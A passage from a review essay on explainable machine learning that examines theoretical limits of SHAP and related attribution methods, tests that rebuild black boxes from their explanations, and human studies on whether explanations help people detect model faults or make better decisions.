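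- The feature can vary continuously over a range that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and the baseline data include values in that range but outside the neighbourhood.
- The model comes from a rich family. Whatever the behaviour near the input, the family contains every model that behaves that way there and consists of two joined linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

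The theorem covers any two behaviours a model could have near the input, such as an output that rises with income and one that falls, and any rule that guesses between them from the attribution alone. The rule's worst-case success rate across models with one behaviour, plus its worst-case success rate across models with the other, is at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 0.7 chance of approval, compared with an average of 0.4. Completeness forces income's contribution to be 0.3, the difference between the two. The contribution is the same whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the applicant's chance, as long as the rest of the curve keeps the average at 0.4. A positive contribution therefore doesn't mean that earning more would help. A contribution of zero means only that the output equals the average,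 and the output may still change steeply with income.

SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that these properties don't make its values a guide to what happens when a feature changes. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's contributions don't have to add up to the output. It doesn't cover gradients either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always reveal whether the output responds to a small enough change.

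The theorem is about the worst case, and the models that training produces might be easier to explain. A second result addresses this possibility with very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for certain baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether attributions could predict how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

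They propose querying the black box directly. To find the true answer in each experiment, they ran the model on 20 copies of the input with different values of one feature. A lender could vary an applicant's income in the same way, with far fewer queries than LIME's default of 5,000. The answer would be exactly right for the values tested, but would cover only those values and one feature at a time.

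### Rebuilding a black box from its explanations

If an explanation really shows how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test. They converted each explanation into one curve per feature, read each curve at a new case's value and added up the readings:

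ŷ(x) = c₀ + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ)

Selbæk and Hammer fitted only the constant c₀, so a good score has to come from the explanation. Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. To get curves from SHAP and LIME, they explained many training cases, sorted the cases into 20 bins by a feature's value, and averaged that feature's contributions in each bin. They used LIME without its own bins so that it gave a slope for each feature, then multiplied the slope by the difference between the case's value and the feature's mean.

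The study covers 13 real and 9 synthetic data sets and four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The R² columns show the share of variation in the black boxes' outputs that the rebuilt predictions reproduced on new cases from the real data sets. The last column compares the predictions with the true outcomes.

| Method | R², curves as given | R², curves rescaled | AUC, curves as given |
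|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

LIME came last, largely because ridge regression shrinks its coefficients too much. Multiplying each curve by a fitted number recovers much of the loss. The shrinkage may matter little to a reader who wants to rank the features by importance, but one who takes the coefficients' sizes literally will underestimate the effects.

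Selbæk and Hammer checked that the test responds to the explanations. When they shuffled the values along each curve, every method did worse than predicting the black box's average output. As a control, they also built curves without any explanation method, by averaging the black box's predictions in the same bins. After rescaling, these curves scored about 0.78. They report that the control scored lower than every explanation method, but they compared it only with SHAP, ALE and partial dependence, and LIME scored lower than the control, at 0.762.

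The test disadvantages LIME in one respect, because it turns explanations of single cases into a summary of the whole model. Selbæk and Hammer also tried a version that keeps LIME's local models and predicts a new case from a weighted average of the nearby ones, but its R² was even lower, at 0.463.

### Why related features change the ranking

SHAP's advantage over partial dependence depends on how the features are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. What this summary misses comes from interactions, which no set of separate curves can show. On five synthetic data sets with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence every time, by 0.005 on average. On the real data, where features are related, SHAP was better on 12 of 13 data sets, by 0.096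 on average.

Unrealistic feature combinations affect partial dependence more for some black boxes than for others. When Selbæk and Hammer gave the synthetic features a correlation of 0.85, the curves reproduced the two kinds of tree model well, with an R² of about 0.9, but the R² for the neural network was only 0.54. They suggest that trees give moderate outputs even for strange inputs, while a neural network's outputs can become extreme, but they didn't test this explanation directly. They also left out one real data set on which partial dependence failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages.

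The same study tested six ways to score explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked how often each method rated the intact version as better. Three of the six, including their own, did so more than 95 per cent of the time. One that rewards explanations for concentrating on a few features rated the damaged version as better about two thirds of the time, so an explanation's brevity is not evidence that it is right.

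### Explained black boxes against additive models

Selbæk and Hammer think their results favour explained black boxes over interpretable models. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, and an additive model of smooth curves trained directly on the outcomes had 0.900. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895, so the explanations contained nearly as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. A user could therefore keep the more accurate black box and still learn almost everything the additive model would show.

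But the explanations' separate curves can't show interactions between features, which are the main reason the black boxes in this study were more accurate than the additive model. SHAP's curves also missed about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, which fits Rudin's argument that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. A defendant whose score depends on an unusual combination of age and criminal record could read every curve correctly and still not learn why the score was high.

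The additive model is less accurate, but its curves give its exact prediction for every person. It had no two-feature terms, which an Explainable Boosting Machine can include, so the loss in AUC from using a readable model may be smaller than the 0.017 observed.

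## Do explanations help people judge models?

An explanation can describe a black box accurately without helping its reader, so researchers also test explanations on people. In these tests, explanations often help people recognise a fault that is obvious once they see it. They help much less when people use a classifier's advice to make decisions, and sometimes make people more likely to follow bad advice. People can predict the output of a small, readable model more easily than that of a black box, but this hasn't improved their decisions.

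### Finding faults with LIME

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. The first used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, in which message headers give away the class. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of the misleading words removed. They then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
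|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion, but no expertise in machine learning, saw both classifiers' predictions for a few posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. They were good at choosing the classifier that would do better in the real world, even though the other one scored higher on held-out data. They did best when the explanations came from LIME.

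No group chose a classifier from the posts alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data set didn't notice the problem. Testing on the web pages would have identified the better classifier without any explanations, but developers don't always have such outside data.

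In the second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words. Each worker read ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Ten workers produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then repeated the task on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took under 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed about 200 words. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers didn't know about.

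For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to classify photographs with snow as wolves. They gave 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two errors, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

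Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, even without explanations. The experiment also tested only a bad classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too.

All three experiments suited LIME because the faults lay in single words or image patches, which LIME highlights. A fault in how a model combines age with blood pressure would be much harder to recognise from a list of weights.

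None of the experiments included a readable model either. A linear classifier could have supplied its own list of heavily weighted words, and workers might have cleaned that list just as well.

### Faults that nobody has pointed out

In the husky study, 12 of the 27 students already suspected the snow before they saw an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a fault they have no reason to suspect. They trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

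They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible irrelevant signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw heat maps, scores for concepts such as stripes, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

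| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. This is slightly harsher than the ratings support. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so they raised some doubt about the faulty model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might still use a classifier that its engineer felt neutral about. The influential training pictures made people equally lukewarm about both models.

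Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. This makes sense, because someone has to think of a concept before the method can test it. Heat maps are similarly limited. To discover from them that a classifier relies on a hospital's tag, an engineer has to examine pictures that contain the tag and ask for the explanation of the class it goes with. Explanations are therefore more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for finding one that nobody suspected.

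The study didn't test LIME with people, and it covered only images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, from tests without people, that some post-hoc methods may reveal unknown signals after all, but people would still have to notice them.

### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand a model should be able to predict its output for a new case. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews (as positive or negative) or people's incomes (as above or below $50,000, based on census data).

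In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the other version, they saw a case and the network's output and predicted the output for an altered copy, first without an explanation and then with one.

The test included equal numbers of the network's correct and incorrect answers, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer. By guessing, they would have scored 50 per cent. Before seeing explanations, students averaged 63 per cent on the reviews and 71 per cent on the income data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added, and how students rated it on a scale of 1 to 7.

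| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, income | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Steps to a different output | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

LIME's gain on the income data is the only statistically significant change in the table, but it could be due to chance. If no explanation helped, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons would give a result this strong. The samples were small, so the other methods may have had benefits that the study couldn't detect.

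One film review shows how explanations can fail at this task. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network classified it as negative. The anchor for the original was the word "bittersweet", which did not indicate what the network would predict without that word. LIME gave all the words tiny weights, which wrongly suggested that changing them would not affect the prediction. Only 7 of 13 student answers were right.

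The students couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. On the film reviews, they rated LIME highest of the five methods, although it improved their predictions by only one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the network's next output correctly. A company that chooses explanations by customer ratings could easily pick a useless one.

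Researchers now often use language models instead of people in such tests because they are cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction isn't evidence that the explanation was useful.

### Making decisions with a classifier's advice

Most people who use a classifier at work want to make the right decisions, and predicting the classifier is at best a means to that. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases. People given both advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people given neither, but only 0.09 better than people given advice alone. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations to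 advice raises them by less than one point.

The true gain may be smaller still, because explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The 0.05 gain could be due to chance. Haag also found no clear difference between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals did worst, at −0.02, but the studies tested them only on people making decisions, not on people affected by those decisions.

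Many earlier experiments had seemed more encouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent. In such a case, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their scores, even if it makes them worse at spotting its mistakes.

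Suppose that, without explanations, people accept 90 per cent of an AI's right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right answers and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. If each question has only two possible answers, their accuracy is:

| | AI is right 95% of the time | AI is right 84% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 88.0% | 83.6% |
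| With explanations | 91.5% | 83.8% |

With the more accurate AI, the explanations seem to help a lot, although people now miss three quarters of its mistakes instead of half. With the less accurate AI, the benefit almost disappears.

Bansal and colleagues, including LIME's lead author, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some workers saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually words LIME picked out.

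People working alone were right on 82 per cent of the beer reviews, and the AI alone on 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. It made them more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

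LIME's faults can't fully account for this result, because explanations that one of the researchers wrote or selected by hand didn't significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, though, 70 per cent of workers who saw these handmade explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

One remedy was to show reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to follow the AI in those cases. But a person who rightly distrusts the AI's answer still has to find the correct one, and people's final accuracy didn't improve.

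Explanations seem most useful when they contain something people don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies on this basis. Explanations helped people detect fake hotel reviews, a task people are bad at. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive, because anyone who can read the text already has most of the information in the highlighted words.

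In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw the AI's advice and the evidence behind it, and some also saw written explanations. Participants overwhelmingly called the evidence the most useful, whether the advice was right or wrong. Those who saw explanations found them more helpful when the AI was right or very confident, which is when they least needed help. People who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use the explanations more, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence.

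### Results from medicine

Studies of whether explanations help doctors have had mixed results, although doctors know far more about their cases than crowd workers do and so might make better use of an explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count ignores the size of each effect, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

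The best positive result comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on patients with melanoma and on those without) of 79.9 per cent when they saw only the AI's predictions, and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations like those a dermatologist might give. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

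Heat maps added little to accuracy in a study of brain scans that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable. The 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The last gain was not statistically significant. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, and they also improved only slightly, which could be due to chance.

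Explanations can occasionally protect people from bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training trying to understand radiology reports. In some tasks where both the readers and the AI were wrong at first, the readers moved towards the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. An obviously bad reason for an answer can make people reconsider it. In the medical review of 13 studies, explanations of incorrect advice also sometimes lowered clinicians' trust.

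Explanations can also raise trust and understanding without any evidence that they improve decisions. One study in the imaging review randomly assigned 118 people to see LIME, another kind of heat map or counterfactual pictures. The counterfactual pictures scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't doctors. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's opinion of an explanation was also a poor guide to its usefulness.

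### Learning from results

People may need practice to learn when an explanation reveals a problem with the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI, and people working with AI. Only 10 of the studies included conditions in which participants were told whether each answer was right.

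When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This could explain why so many experiments found little benefit from explanations. A person who never learns which answers were wrong can't discover that the AI tends to be mistaken when it highlights the edge of a scan, for example. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues also counts against a simple version of this idea. Its participants learned after each review whether they had been right, yet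 seeing explanations with a confidence score helped them no more than seeing the score alone.

Feedback is also hard to get in many of the settings where people most want explanations. A parole board never finds out whether a prisoner it refused to release would have committed another crime.

### Whether readable models do better

Few experiments directly compare readable models with black boxes that come with post-hoc explanations. Haag wanted to know which helps people more, but left the question to future research because most of the available studies used post-hoc methods.

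The largest study of readable models, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), compares them with black boxes that have no explanation. In the study, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

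People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates, and people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model were worst. But the two-feature group followed the model's estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped on typical apartments, where the model's estimates were better than their own.

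The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the odd layout, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the cause was on their screen. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high.

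Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment, and two further experiments support this. When people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights became better at correcting its mistakes. When the experimenters flagged an apartment as unusual on the screen, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Both remedies are easy to apply, and a hospital or bank could also use them with a black box.

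These results are a problem for Rudin's claim that a judge who can read a model will use it better, but they matter less for her claim that experts can find a model's faults before anyone uses it. The participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, and nobody asked them to check the model. The researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data were specialists looking for such problems.

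The form of a readable model may matter, as it seemed to in the small study of CALM's curves. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, a prototype network explained its outputs by showing similar cases. These explanations raised students' accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the output for an altered copy of a case, but not when they had to remember what they had learned and apply it to new cases.

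People may also overestimate how well they understand a readable model. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) gave 108 people additive models of bicycle rentals, and adapted the graphs to individual needs for some participants. Both groups reported a strong understanding of the models, and the adapted graphs didn't significantly improve the insights people drew. The study didn't compare these models with a black box.

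Professional data scientists make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how they use additive models and SHAP, observing 11 at work and surveying another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. People can misread an additive model's graphs even though the graphs represent the model exactly.
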